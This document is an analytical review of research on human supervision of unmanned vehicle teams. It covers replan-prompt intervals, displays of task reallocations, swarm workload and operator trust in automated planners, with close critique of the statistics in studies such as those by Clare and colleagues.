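People replanned at about the same average pace whatever the starting prompt interval, but their results differed. They found the fewest targets and tracked them for the smallest share of the time when the interval started at 30 seconds, and they destroyed the most hostile targets when it started at 45 seconds (p < 0.001 for all three measures). The area searched did not differ significantly (p = 0.214). If the prompts caused these differences, the intervals people chose should also have predicted performance, but the time-weighted prompt interval did not correlate significantly with any of the four measures.

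The three differences are unlikely to be due to chance, since each would remain significant after a strict correction for the 22 tests that Clare and colleagues report in their summary of results. However, the three measures are not independent. The vehicles must find a target before they can track or destroy it, so a single difference in finding targets could produce all three results.

Interruptions may also have hurt performance. Each prompt takes a moment of attention even if the operator ignores it, and an operator at the median setting would have received up to 30 prompts after a 30-second start and about 10 after a 120-second start. But if interruptions throughout the mission were the cause, operators who chose longer intervals should have performed better, and the study found no such correlation. With 77 missions, it would normally have detected a correlation above about 0.3.

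This is evidence against interruption but doesn't rule it out, because operators with the same time-weighted average can receive different numbers of prompts. The operator in the earlier example, who spent 5 minutes at 30 seconds and 10 minutes at 90, would receive about 17 prompts, while one who stayed at 70 seconds throughout would have the same average but receive only about 13. The correlation would also miss an effect that peaked at a middle value, such as the peak in hostile targets destroyed after the 45-second start.

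Early habits could explain why the starting value mattered more than the later settings. An operator prompted every 30 seconds might spend the opening minutes in the schedule comparison tool, with the map out of sight, and find targets late. Slowing the prompts afterwards would not recover the lost time. Operators' replanning intervals varied less after a 30-second start than after a 120-second start, which fits this explanation because the early prompts may have led more people to replan at a similar, rapid pace. However, operators who started at 30 seconds did not replan significantly more often over the whole mission, so any early burst must have been small or offset by slower replanning later. The software recorded every action, so a minute-by-minute count of replans could have tested the idea, but Clare and colleagues report only averages for the whole mission.

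Differences between the missions might also explain the results. Clare and colleagues describe the missions as different but similar in difficulty, and say that they varied the order of the starting intervals. They do not say whether each mission was used with all three intervals. If the 30-second start was always paired with the same mission, and that mission's targets were harder to find, the results would look much as they do. The three measures that depend on where the targets are and how they move all differed, while area searched, utilization, the average replanning interval and the operators' own ratings did not.

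The size of the effects makes this explanation more plausible. The starting interval accounts for about 31% of the variation in ranks for hostile targets destroyed, and about 21% for each of the other two measures. Effects this large would be surprising from a setting that people could change within seconds and that left their average pace of replanning about the same, but a different arrangement of targets could easily produce them.

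The published results are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, and they are some evidence against constant interruption as the cause, but either early habits or differences between the missions could still explain them. Rotating the missions among the three starting intervals would separate these two explanations. Clare and colleagues present the poor results from the 30-second start as confirmation of the earlier experiment, where frequent prompts also went with worse performance. The agreement gives their interpretation some support, but the earlier experiment also used a different mission for each interval, so differences between missions could have affected both results.

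### Whether the dial evened out the workload

Neither utilization (p = 0.318) nor operators' ratings of their own workload (p = 0.931) differed significantly between the three starting intervals. In the fixed-interval experiment, more frequent prompts had raised workload. Clare and colleagues conclude that the dial let operators moderate their workload until it no longer differed between the starting intervals.

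A non-significant difference can still be large enough to matter. Suppose utilization averaged 3 percentage points higher after a 30-second start than after a 120-second start, with a standard deviation of 7 points between operators. With 29 missions in each condition, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.6 to 6.6 points. The difference would not be statistically significant because the interval includes zero, but the data would also be consistent with a difference of 6.6 points, or about a minute of extra work in a 15-minute mission.

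To conclude that workloads were practically equal, the researchers would have to decide in advance how large a difference they could ignore, then show that the whole confidence interval lay within that limit. In this example, if the limit were 3 points, even an observed difference of zero would not be enough, because the interval would run from −3.6 to 3.6. The study reports no such limit or confidence interval.

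Its statistical test also treated the 87 missions as if a different person had done each one, which can hide a small effect, as in the earlier analysis of utilization. This matters more for the workload result than for the performance result, because the differences in performance were large enough to be significant anyway.

Even if workload was equal, the dial may not have been the reason. Operators could already replan whenever they liked in the earlier experiment, which had shorter missions and different participants. In the later experiment, everyone had some practice with the system, and they replanned at roughly the same average rate whatever the starting prompts. The similar rates alone could have produced similar utilization. A comparison group with the same starting intervals but no dial would have shown how much the dial contributed.

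### Two accounts of the same experiment

In an earlier conference abstract, *Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, presented in August 2010, Maere, Clare and Cummings report that operators favoured particular intervals regardless of the starting value. The 2012 article instead emphasizes the starting value's influence. Both could be partly right if operators who used the dial moved towards intervals they liked, while the others stayed at the default. The final settings calculated above fit that explanation.

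Maere and colleagues also write that more replanning caused the system to destroy more targets but track them less well. The increase in destroyed targets is plausible, since replanning sooner would release waiting attack tasks sooner. Vehicles diverted to new tasks might then spend less time following known targets.

However, the operators chose how often to replan, so better performance could have led to more replanning. An operator who finds more hostile targets has more attack tasks to approve, and so more reason to open the schedule comparison tool. Being quick with the display may also lead an operator to replan more and destroy more targets. The 2012 article neither replicates nor refutes the finding, because it reports how performance related to the prompt interval but not to how often operators actually replanned.

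If the trade-off is real, no single replanning rate is best for every mission. A team that mainly watches known targets would want to replan less often than one that has to attack them quickly.

### Defaults and prompts triggered by events

About four operators in ten kept the interval they were given, so the choice of default matters. The results of the dial experiment favour a default of 45 seconds over 30, as do those of a more demanding test reported by Clare. In that test, 31 people supervised faster vehicles and 20 targets, with fixed prompts every 30 or 45 seconds. Average utilization stayed above 70% for almost the entire mission at the 30-second interval, but only briefly, near the start, at 45 seconds. Despite the extra work at 30 seconds, performance did not differ significantly.

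The choice between 45 and 120 seconds as the starting interval is less clear. Operators destroyed more hostile targets when they started at 45, but they found and tracked targets well from either setting, and most of those who started at 120 changed it. Operators with earlier experience of the system tended to finish with longer intervals than those who had just been trained (p = 0.061), which is weak evidence that the best default may change with practice.

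An adjustable interval is easy to provide and most people used it, but the experiment gives no evidence that it improved performance. A design that relies on it to control workload would also have to account for how often people replan unprompted, because less frequent prompts do little to reduce the workload of an operator who keeps opening the tool.

A prompt can instead depend on what has happened in the mission. In later versions of OPS-USERS, the button turned green whenever a new plan scored at least 5% better than the current one, with no minimum time between prompts.

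Clare analysed 60 twenty-minute missions in which 30 people received prompts of this kind. In the 11 missions that covered the most ground, operators replanned and created search tasks more often than in the 26 that covered the least, and they spent less time on each replan. Frequent replanning can therefore accompany good performance, and an operator who quickly adds a search task and approves the new plan may be correcting a real weakness in the planner. But operators' behaviour did not differ significantly between the missions with the most targets found and those with the fewest. Like the trade-off in the conference abstract, the coverage pattern could also reflect differences between the people who replanned often and those who did not, rather than an effect of replanning. The experiment did not compare event-triggered prompts with timed ones, so it does not show which work better.

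Prompts that have no connection to events can confuse people. In *Using Variable-Rate Alerting to Counter Boredom in Human Supervisory Control*, Mkrtchyan, Macbeth and colleagues tested chimes meant to draw bored operators back to the OPS-USERS screen. Nine people each did two four-hour missions, one with chimes and one without. The number of chimes rose and fell on a schedule fixed in advance. The missions contained only six targets, and the essential tasks took about 2% of the operators' time.

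The chimes brought no overall improvement. Some participants were already working with the system when a chime sounded and could not understand why it was alerting them. The most distracted participant scored above the group's average for missions with chimes and below its average for missions without them, which Mkrtchyan and colleagues take as a sign that alerts may help such people. But his score was lower with the chimes than without, and the mission with chimes was his first, so it is hard to tell whether they helped him. The researchers suggest that future alerts could depend on the mission's tasks or on what the operator is doing.

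*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (2011) describes software assistants that watch a team carry out a plan and estimate how valuable each possible alert would be to the user, so they can leave out unwanted ones. The value of a prompt to replan would depend on timing as well as the gain in the plan's score. A 5% improvement that will still be available in a minute can wait while the operator identifies a target, but the same improvement may deserve an immediate prompt if a vehicle is about to pass the last point from which it could reach the new task.

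Event-triggered prompts would still need a limit on how often they interrupt the operator, because one event can lead to several new plans in quick succession. If a vehicle fails and three better plans appear over the next 20 seconds, a minimum gap of 30 seconds between prompts would combine them into one or two decisions. Prompts about a lost vehicle or an expiring target could be exempt.

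## Showing or hiding reallocations from the operator

Even with a minimum gap between prompts, designers must decide how the software handles reallocations that don't trigger a prompt. It can hold each change until the operator approves it, make the change immediately and report it, or let vehicles swap tasks unseen within a plan the operator has already approved, as OPS-USERS did.

### Approval, notification and silent swaps

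Under an approval rule, a vehicle keeps its old task until the operator approves a change. The operator can refuse a swap that scores well but doesn't account for information the planner lacks, such as a warning that has just come in by chat. The operator's workload rises with the number of changes. In the earlier example of two nearly equal allocations, a planner running once a second changed its plan about 28 times a minute. If each approval took 5 seconds, the operator would need 140 seconds of work for every minute of the mission. Many answers would also come too late, after the vehicles had moved and the comparison behind the proposal no longer held.

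Operator approval also requires a working radio link. Cummings and colleagues chose a decentralized planner partly so that vehicles could keep working when their link to the ground station was intermittent or lost. A vehicle that needed permission to take over a neighbour's task would have to wait for the link to return.

With notification, the vehicles act without waiting, and the operator can object afterwards. But objecting means another reallocation, and by then a vehicle may be halfway to its new target. Unless the planner also treats the objection as a constraint, it may make the same swap again, because the scores that led to it haven't changed. Notification also works only if the operator notices the report.

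When vehicles swap tasks without showing the operator, the swaps take none of the operator's time. In OPS-USERS, the vehicles exchanged positions, planned routes and target estimates once a second, and could redistribute the approved tasks each time, or about 600 times in a 10-minute mission. They also decided for themselves when to refuel, and could refuel early if that let them finish more tasks on time.

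With this arrangement, the display can stay the same while the allocation keeps changing. Suppose the approved plan has six tasks, and the fixed-wing aircraft and the boat trade two tracking tasks back and forth ten times in two minutes. Each trade moves a third of the tasks to a different vehicle. The schedule comparison tool left out assignments, so an operator who checked the plan there might see no change.

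The map would give a different impression because it shows where the vehicles are. The operator might see the boat turn round several times for no apparent reason, mistake this for a fault, and create a search task to correct it, causing another reallocation. Hiding assignments saves less attention if the vehicles' movements still puzzle the operator.

Cummings and colleagues argue that managing tasks rather than individual vehicles substantially reduces an operator's workload. That is plausible, but their experiment did not test the effect of hiding swaps, because it had no comparison group that had to approve swaps or was told about them. It also removed several reasons for caring which vehicle had a task. Nothing could destroy the vehicles, and the planner treated their condition and abilities as certain. In a real mission, an operator might want to know that a swap has sent a vehicle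 with a failing engine toward a defended area.

### Noticing what has changed

Experiments with air-defence displays show that people easily miss changes on a busy map. Smallman and St. John's *Improving Recovery from Multi-task Interruptions Using an Intelligent Change Awareness Tool* reviews two experiments on Change History Explicit (CHEX), a table beside the map that lists changes to aircraft as they happen. Each row gives the time, the aircraft's number and a short description. Clicking a row highlights the aircraft on the map, and clicking an aircraft highlights its rows.

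In the first experiment, undergraduates watched a map of either 13 or 40 aircraft and reported the most threatening changes, such as a new course or speed. They sometimes had to leave the map to do mental arithmetic for a minute. With tools comparable to those in navy control rooms, they correctly identified only 34% of the critical changes. They had expected to do better, and their confidence ratings fell by 26% after they tried the task.

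A plain list of changes improved performance, but adding red circles around the changed aircraft did not improve it further. On the crowded map, people with CHEX identified changes 80% faster than those with the basic display and 40% faster than those with the circles.

In the second experiment, reported in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, St. John, Smallman and Manes tested what people could recover after an interruption. They divided 35 people among five versions of the display. Each person did three 15-minute sessions, with about 50 aircraft on the map and an average of 36 significant changes per session. The screen went blank five times in each session, three times for 30 seconds and twice for 120, while the aircraft kept moving.

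People with the basic display reported about 60% of the changes, and took an average of 23 seconds to report a change that had happened during an interruption. Those with CHEX took 10 seconds and missed no changes. Those with a replay button, which showed the missed period at 20 times normal speed, reported no more changes than people with the basic display and took an average of 32 seconds after an interruption. They still used the button more than 30 times a session, or about six times per interruption.

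Another version marked the changed aircraft with red triangles but did not describe the change. With it, people missed few changes but made more mistakes about what had changed than with any other version. A vehicle icon that flashes when its assignment changes would probably have the same weakness, because the operator would still have to work out which task had moved and where. A more useful display would name the task, the old vehicle and the new one in a single line, and highlight both vehicles on the map.

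These experiments concerned changes in aircraft behaviour, not task assignments, so applying them to reallocation takes some judgement. Reallocations are easier to log in one respect, because the planner has an exact record of the assignments it has changed and needs no extra software to detect them. However, reassignments often come in groups. Under CBBA's release rule, a single lost bid can cause four or five changes, and a table with a separate row for each would obscure their shared cause.

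### Why a list of changes can make things worse

Participants in both CHEX experiments had little to do except find changes, whereas a supervisor of unmanned vehicles has other work as well. *Supporting dynamic change detection* describes a test of CHEX in which 51 students at Université Laval had other tasks too. They classified aircraft by threat, judged how soon each hostile one would reach their ship, and fired missiles at the hostile ones. They also had to notice when a harmless or doubtful aircraft turned hostile. Half of the students had the CHEX table.

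Each student faced 128 of these critical changes over 64 minutes. Those with CHEX missed 14.9%, or about 19, and those without it missed 13.2%, or about 17, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.303). But the CHEX group rated their mental load higher, at 7.2 out of 10 compared with 6.3 (p = 0.020), and let more hostile aircraft hit the ship (p = 0.008). Eye tracking showed that they spent only 2.4% of the time looking at the CHEX table. They were also more likely to look at a changed aircraft, or at its row in the table, without registering the change.

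Another 39 students, whose only task was to detect changes, missed fewer with the same table (p < 0.001) and rated their mental load lower. Competing work therefore seems to have made the table a burden.

The design of the table may have added to the problem. St. John and colleagues listed only significant changes and played a sound for each. The Laval version was silent and listed every change, although 25 of the 33 in each four-minute scenario were unimportant. Filtering the entries might have made the table useful even to busy people, but the experiment did not test this. A log of every reassignment, most of them trivial, would be much more like the Laval table than the original.

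*Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, by Scott, Mercier and colleagues, reports the test that most closely resembles supervising a vehicle team. Nine students at MIT each managed four identical aircraft for 35 minutes. Six times, they had to go to another room and spend about two minutes finding places on an online map. When they returned, they had to deal with whatever had happened and then report the events they had missed.

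The study compared three versions of the display, each with a separate group. The first had only the normal displays, including a message history. The second added a timeline of icons, or bookmarks, for past events, and clicking one showed the map as it was at that moment. The third also let people replay any stretch of the mission at about ten times normal speed.

People with either aid reported 90% of the events, while those without one reported 75%. Scott and colleagues describe this only as a trend. Recovery times did not differ significantly between the three versions (p = 0.632). Scott and colleagues also write that the aids led to significantly more accurate decisions in simple situations, but the p-value was 0.102, above even their lenient cut-off of 0.1. With so few participants, the study's observations of how people used the display are more useful than its averages.

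Operators relied on the bookmarks for new threats and targets to decide what to do. The bookmarks for changes in an aircraft's status, such as a new route, were mostly clutter, and operators used them only to fill in the report afterwards. A new route was roughly the closest thing to a reallocation in this mission. The four aircraft were identical, though, so which one changed route may have mattered less than it would in a mixed team.

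People using the replay window also had trouble relating past events to the current situation, which matters for reassignments. Scott and colleagues suggest drawing past events as traces on the live map. A reassigned target could have a faint line from its previous vehicle beside the solid line from its present one. A later experiment with a mission commander overseeing a team of UAV operators did find that an interruption aid made recovery faster and more accurate, according to the University of Waterloo's *Interruption Recovery Aids for Mission Control Operations*.

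A display could shorten the list by showing only how the current allocation differs from the one the operator last saw. In the example of two nearly equal allocations, an operator who looked away for two minutes would return to about 56 logged changes of plan. But the team can only be following allocation A or allocation B, and there is about a 48% chance that it is following a different one from before. The display would therefore show a single line about half the time and nothing otherwise.

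Because this comparison hides reversals, an operator who sees an unchanged plan cannot tell that it changed 56 times in between. A count of recent reversals beside the plan would show how unstable it had been without listing every swap.

### One commander and about 100 vehicles

In a large swarm, even a filtered list may be too long. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied such a swarm outside the laboratory in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* The swarm belonged to a team in OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics (OFFSET), a programme of the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA). In November 2021, its small drones and ground robots searched a mock town at an army training site for coded tags that stood for hostile fighters, explosives and useful intelligence.

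The commander gave orders called tactics, such as surveying the outside of a building. A tactic could name particular vehicles, name a labelled group, or leave the choice to a central program called the dispatcher, which picked nearby vehicles with the right equipment. A survey might need several drones with forward-facing cameras and one with a downward-facing camera, but the drones could be any model. When a drone's battery ran low, another could automatically take its place.

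The commander would find it hard to approve those replacements one at a time. The drones' batteries lasted 10 to 20 minutes, so keeping 80 drones in the air would require four to eight replacements a minute. If each approval took 5 seconds, the commander would spend 20 to 40 seconds of every minute on approvals, in addition to the time needed to give new orders.

The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and looked down on a three-dimensional model of the town, where vehicles that shared a tactic appeared as a group in one colour. A permanent display showed the number of available vehicles of each type. A panel to the left listed the tactics in progress, and another reported new sightings and vehicles that the simulated enemy had disabled. The commander could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, equipment, current task and planned route.

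Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from measurements that included heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. They classified a score of 60 or more as overload. Of 12,181 usable estimates from 12 shifts, 377 (about 3%) reached that level. The proportion was 16% (70 of 432) when the swarm was busiest, during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors in which the team was trying to keep as many vehicles moving as possible.

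The highest score, 70.2, came during that shift, while the commander was trying to find out which vehicles were still blocked and whether those flying back had finished their work or been disabled. Disabled drones and drones that had completed a tactic both returned to the launch area automatically, so their movements looked alike. The longest period of overload, also during that shift, lasted 3 minutes and 35 seconds, while the commander was trying to work out how many vehicles were still active, how many were disabled and how many drones needed new batteries.

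Letting the dispatcher choose vehicles probably saved effort, since Adams and colleagues report that workload tended to be higher when commanders specified vehicles themselves. But the commander still needed some information about individual vehicles, in a form that was quick to read. Separate totals for vehicles that had finished, been disabled or run low on power might have been enough to answer the questions that came up in both periods, without an alert for every vehicle.

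The 3% figure is less reassuring because both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project for four years, and because people in the field changed the swarm's batteries and watched for hazards. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET team that divided the work among five roles. Its swarm commander planned the mission but did not directly command the vehicles.

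The workload estimates also did not directly measure visual workload, the part the display affects most. The commanders could not wear the eye tracker with the headset, so Adams and colleagues used an average from a model of a different task for the visual part of the score. A cluttered display could therefore raise the total only indirectly, for example by increasing the commander's heart rate. Stress could also raise the total, and the commander reported high stress during the demonstration.

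### Awareness of who is doing what

The OFFSET, CHEX and OPS-USERS studies give only indirect evidence of how reallocation affects an operator's awareness. The OFFSET team measured workload, stress and fatigue rather than situation awareness. The CHEX experiments measured whether people noticed changes, but no software was reallocating tasks. In OPS-USERS the vehicles could swap tasks constantly, but the researchers did not ask operators whether they knew which vehicle was doing what.

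A direct test could pause a simulated mission at unexpected moments, hide the map, and ask operators which vehicle would reach a given target next and what the team would lose if a given vehicle failed. Groups of operators would supervise the same sequence of reallocations with approval, notification or silent swapping. Half the missions would use identical vehicles and half a mixed team.

The researchers would have to measure operators' decisions as well as their answers to questions about the vehicles. An operator who isn't told when two identical drones swap tasks might not know which one is watching a bridge, yet still make every decision correctly. Counting that as a failure of awareness would favour displays that show unnecessary detail. If operators supervising different types of vehicle gave wrong answers and also made worse decisions when swaps were hidden, the swaps would have been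 worth showing.

### When the vehicle's identity matters

Hiding swaps is easiest to justify when the vehicles are interchangeable for the task. In the OFFSET exercises, a drone watching one side of a building might run low on power and hand over to another with the same forward-facing camera. If the replacement arrives in time, the commander still has a view of that side and has no decision to make, so a message about the handover would only be a distraction.

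In a mixed team, a swap can matter to the operator even when every task is still covered. Suppose the team's only armed aircraft is following an unidentified target, while an unarmed aircraft follows another target 6 kilometres away. The planner swaps their tasks to save fuel. Both targets are still being followed, so the plan the operator approved is intact. But if the operator then identifies the first target as hostile, the armed aircraft needs 200 seconds to return at 30 metres per second. An operator who was about to make that identification would have had a good reason to refuse the swap.

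The planner could avoid this mistake itself if its score included the value of keeping the armed aircraft close to unidentified targets. The argument for showing a swap therefore depends on how much the score leaves out. Differences in fuel use are easy to include, but it is harder to put a number on the risk of sending a noisy aircraft over a village, or on an operator's suspicion about a target that no sensor has confirmed.

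This suggests that the consequences of a swap should determine whether the operator is shown it. Vehicles could trade tasks without notifying the operator if the replacement had the same sensors and weapons, would arrive at about the same time and faced no greater risk. The software would report any other swap, and would ask for approval if the change would be hard to undo, such as sending a vehicle too far away to return. The operator could still see unreported swaps by pointing at a vehicle, as in OFFSET.

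Small differences can add up under such a rule. If the software reports only swaps that delay a task by more than 15 seconds, ten swaps that each add 10 seconds would go unreported, although the task would start 100 seconds late. If the software compared each new plan with the one the operator last saw, rather than with the plan from one second earlier, it would report the second swap, when the total delay reached 20 seconds.

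## Trust in a planner that changes its mind

An operator who sees tasks move between vehicles on the map has to decide how far to rely on the planner. Suppose the planner moves a tracking task from a boat to a fixed-wing aircraft, then moves it back a minute later. The operator might lose trust because the plan keeps changing, because nothing on the screen explains the changes, or because at least one of the assignments looks like a mistake. The remedies would be a steadier plan, a better display and a better planner, respectively.

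A single trust rating can't show whether an operator distrusts the planner because its plans change, because the changes aren't explained, or because it makes mistakes, but the pattern of ratings and behaviour might. If the operator dislikes change itself, ratings should fall after a reallocation even when the operator knows the reason and the mission is going well. The operator might also reject good proposals simply because they move many tasks. If the problem is missing explanations, ratings should hold up after a change with a visible cause, such as a lost vehicle, and fall after a change with no visible cause. The operator might also replan needlessly, repeatedly opening the schedule comparison tool to see whether a change will last. If the planner is making mistakes, ratings should fall after missed targets even when the plan never changes, and the operator should mostly reject the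 bad proposals.

Accepting plans without checking them is harder to interpret. Operators may do it because they trust the planner highly, because the plan changes too fast to be worth checking, or because they lack time. One participant in an experiment by Clare wrote that it was easier to just trust the planner when a lot was happening, but Clare doubts that this shows an increase in trust.

Trust also differs from justified reliance, which means relying on the planner when it is likely to do better than the operator could in the time available. Suppose 16 of 20 proposals would improve the plan and 4 would harm it. One operator accepts only the 16 good ones, while another accepts 12 good ones and all 4 bad ones. Both accept 80% of proposals and might rate their trust at 5 out of 7, but only the first operator's reliance is justified.

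### A model of trust and intervention

In Clare's thesis, a computer model of OPS-USERS operators links trust to how often an operator intervenes. Clare built the model from the 60 missions with event-triggered prompts. The operators in those missions had not rated their trust, so he used their satisfaction with the planner's schedules as a substitute. Operators were less satisfied in the missions that covered the most ground than in those that covered the least (p = 0.007). Less satisfied operators also created more search tasks (correlation −0.394, p = 0.002).

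In Clare's explanation, the best operators recognized that the planner was weak at searching and compensated for it. Creating many search tasks could also make operators less satisfied, because it gives them more chances to see the planner leave one out.

In the model, a simulated operator notices, after a delay, how fast the vehicles are covering new ground, and compares this with an expected rate:

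gap = (expected rate − perceived rate) ÷ expected rate

A curve converts the gap into a perceived capability for the planner, between 0 and 100%, which drops quickly as the gap grows from zero to about 30%. Trust then moves gradually towards that figure:

change in trust per minute = (perceived capability − trust) ÷ time constant in minutes

Suppose an operator expects the vehicles to search 4 map cells a second but perceives 3, a gap of 25%. Suppose also that the curve converts this gap into a capability of 40%, trust starts at 80% and the time constant is 5 minutes. Trust then falls to about 55% after 5 minutes. Meanwhile, the operator's expectations drift towards the perceived rate, which narrows the gap.

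Lower trust leads the simulated operator to create more search tasks, which affects the search itself:

new cells searched per second = (planner's own search speed + operator's contribution) × share of the map not yet searched

Clare estimated that the planner alone searched 2.9 cells a second, based on one mission in which the operator accepted every plan. Compared with that estimate, operators in the missions that covered the least ground slowed the search by 0.5 cells a second, while those in the missions that covered the most sped it up by 2.0. The first group created about 2.4 search tasks every two minutes and the second about 4.4. The operator's contribution shrinks once utilization passes 70%, so an operator with very little trust can intervene too much. Simulated missions covered the most ground when trust started between 25% and 50%, although Clare cautions that these percentages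 have no practical meaning outside the model.

The model has no variable for plan churn. If the vehicles swapped tasks every second and still covered new ground at the same rate, the simulated operator would trust the planner as much as under a fixed plan. Simulated trust falls only when results fall short of expectations, so the model cannot be used to test whether plan changes or a lack of explanation also reduce trust.

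Trust can also fall when the planner is working as well as ever. Once the vehicles have searched half the map, the planner working alone covers new ground at 1.45 cells a second instead of 2.9, because half of the cells are no longer new. If expectations fall more slowly than coverage does, the gap between them widens and trust drops. A real operator who judged the planner by new ground covered would make the same mistake, so a trust rating that declines during a mission is weak evidence that the planner has become worse or changed its plan too often.

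### How much the model's fit proves

The model accounted for about 98% of the variation in area searched over time in the original missions, whether Clare fitted it to all of them or separately to those that covered the most and least ground. In the more demanding test with faster vehicles, it accounted for at least 93%.

These figures are weak evidence about trust, because the area searched follows a simple curve that rises quickly and then levels off. The same equation accounted for 99% of the variation in the always-accepting operator's mission even when the operator's contribution was set to zero, which removes any effect of trust.

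The rate at which operators created search tasks is a better measure for checking the model, because trust drives it directly. The model accounted for 40% of the variation in this rate across all the original missions, 35% in those with the most ground covered and 1% in those with the least. In the more demanding test, it accounted for 78% and 96% at the two prompt intervals. However, a 10-minute mission measured every two minutes yields only about five values, and the fitting procedure could adjust about as many settings, including the operator's initial trust. Neither set of missions included trust ratings to compare with the simulated ones.

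Clare also applied the model to an experiment in which pairs of people supervised 24 simulated search-and-rescue robots. Many participants complained that the robots returned to places they had already explored and left others unexplored. Participants spent more time steering robots by hand in later missions (p < 0.001), which Clare attributes to a loss of trust. Practice at steering could also explain the increase. Even if trust did fall, it is unclear from the complaints whether the cause was the robots' visible changes of direction or their poor searching, since doubling back involved both.

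### An attempt to set trust in advance

Clare, Cummings and Repenning (2015), in *Influencing Trust for Human-Automation Collaborative Scheduling of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles*, tested whether changing operators' initial trust would change their results. Clare's thesis describes the experiment in detail. Forty-eight students and researchers at MIT each supervised two 20-minute missions in OPS-USERS. After training, 16 participants read six comments from earlier users who had praised the planner as fast and smart. Another 16 read six comments from users who had disliked its decisions, and the remaining 16 read no comments.

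The experiment also varied a graph that showed the area searched so far against a reference line. Participants took the line to be the average for earlier users, but for half of them it came from the best missions in an earlier experiment, and for the other half from the worst. The graph ran two minutes late in one of each participant's two missions. Every two minutes, participants rated from 1 to 7 how well the system was performing, how well they expected it to perform, and how much they trusted the planner.

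During the missions, people who had read praise rated their trust 15% higher than those who had read nothing (p = 0.009) and 24% higher than those who had read criticism (p < 0.001). Criticism did not significantly lower trust compared with reading nothing (p = 0.300). Trust did not differ significantly between the three groups in a 12-question survey at the end of the experiment.

The area searched was almost identical in the three groups (p = 0.984). The groups' results differed most clearly in how often operators wrongly destroyed a target. This happened in 14 of the 96 missions, 11 of them by people who had read criticism. Since each person did two missions, as few as six people could account for all 11. The group that read criticism also took longer to answer two of the chat questions, which Clare takes as a sign that they had less attention to spare and may have misread their orders.

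The reference line affected people's mood more than their trust. In written comments, 79% of those with the high line mentioned pressure or frustration, compared with 13% of those with the low line. Those with the high line were also 30% less confident in their own performance (p < 0.001). Trust in the planner did not differ significantly between the two groups, so frustration is a poor substitute for a trust rating. The late graph had no significant effect on any rating.

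In the 2015 article, Clare and colleagues emphasize results for the 18 participants who played video games at least weekly. Gamers who had read criticism searched 66.0% of the map, compared with 59.6% for those who had read praise (p = 0.086). The gamers who had read criticism also replanned more often (p = 0.015) and created more search tasks (p = 0.036). Clare and colleagues conclude that gamers tend to trust automation too much and that lowering their initial trust improved performance.

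The data don't fully support that conclusion. The comparison involved only 11 people, and Clare looked at gamers separately after seeing how strongly gaming predicted utilization. Gamers who had read criticism did not report significantly less trust than those who had read nothing (p = 0.592), nor did they search significantly more of the map. The contrast may show harm from praise more than benefit from criticism. If gamers searched more after reading criticism while the group averages stayed level, the other participants must have searched less, by about 3 percentage points on a rough calculation. That difference was not significant either, but it is a reason not to recommend the treatment for everyone.

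Military experience may also be linked to lower trust, but the evidence is weak because only five participants had it. They averaged 0.8 on the final trust survey, which ran from −28 to 44, while the rest averaged 14.3 (p = 0.085).

### What operators said about losing trust

Trust fell during the missions (p < 0.001) while the gap between expected and perceived performance grew to about 10%, as the model assumes. Clare acknowledges that this correlation does not establish causation. When asked directly, 42% of participants said their trust had decreased, 17% that it had increased, and 21% that it had done both.

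Participants lost trust in the planner partly because it made mistakes, such as leaving out a high-priority task, and partly because they did not understand its plans. One participant lost trust whenever an unexpected path appeared. About a third wanted to assign vehicles by hand because they disagreed with the planner's choice, but Clare notes that the planner may have been accounting for fuel, speed or equipment that they had not considered. If so, a correct assignment would have looked like an error to them because it came without an explanation.

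No participant Clare quotes blames a change of plan in itself. One participant's trust rose after they altered the planner's priorities and saw the assignments change. They would have known why the assignments changed, so the comment suggests that a change can increase trust when the operator knows the reason for it. But this is one person's comment, and the experiment did not vary how often or how much the plan changed.

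### Forecasts that change

Weather forecasts offer more direct evidence, because experimenters can make a forecast change without making it wrong. Burgeno and Joslyn (2020), in *The Impact of Weather Forecast Inconsistency on User Trust*, asked students to advise schools on whether to close for snow. The students saw a forecast on Monday for Wednesday's snowfall and another on Tuesday, and were to recommend closing if they expected at least six inches. They lost points if a school closed unnecessarily, and three times as many if it stayed open in heavy snow. After learning how much snow had fallen, they rated their trust in that week's forecasts on a six-point scale.

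Tuesday's forecast differed from Monday's in half of the main trials. It was also wrong by two inches in half of the main trials, and this error always made it favor the wrong decision. Three experiments, with 683 participants in the analysis, repeated this design with different snowfall figures.

| Average trust after the outcome | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast unchanged, and right | 3.45 | 3.54 | 3.70 |
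| Forecast changed, and right | 3.25 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Forecast unchanged, and wrong | 2.96 | 3.10 | 3.11 |
| Forecast changed, and wrong | 2.90 | 2.96 | 2.89 |

Both change and error lowered trust in all three experiments, and error lowered it more. The third experiment makes the fairest comparison, because its changes were as large as its errors and also crossed the six-inch line. Change lowered trust by 0.49 points among forecasts that proved right, and error lowered it by 0.59 points among forecasts that stayed the same. The effects of change and error on trust may therefore be fairly close when both matter equally to the decision.

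Forecast changes also affected participants' decisions. In the second experiment, when Tuesday's forecast was four inches, participants closed schools 23% of the time if the forecast had changed since Monday and 9% if it had not. They seem to have taken the change as a sign of uncertainty and acted cautiously. An operator who did the same might keep a vehicle in reserve or create an extra search task. A log would record either as an intervention, whether or not the operator distrusted the planner.

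### From snow to vehicles

These results make it plausible that reallocation can reduce trust even when the new plan is good. The effect is unlikely to be the same size, because each forecast changed at most once, while a planner can change a plan many times a minute. Burgeno and Joslyn found little sign that distrust built up over six changed forecasts from the same provider, but a planner can make far more than six changes.

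A plan also commits vehicles to act, whereas a forecast only describes what is likely to happen. Burgeno and Joslyn suggest that people may be less tolerant of inconsistent advice than of inconsistent predictions, and a proposed plan is closer to advice.

Participants also soon learned whether the forecast had been right, whereas an operator seldom finds out how the rejected plan would have turned out. Changes affected trust less before participants learned the outcome than afterwards, so the experiments do not support the idea that this lack of feedback makes changes weigh more heavily in an operator's judgement.

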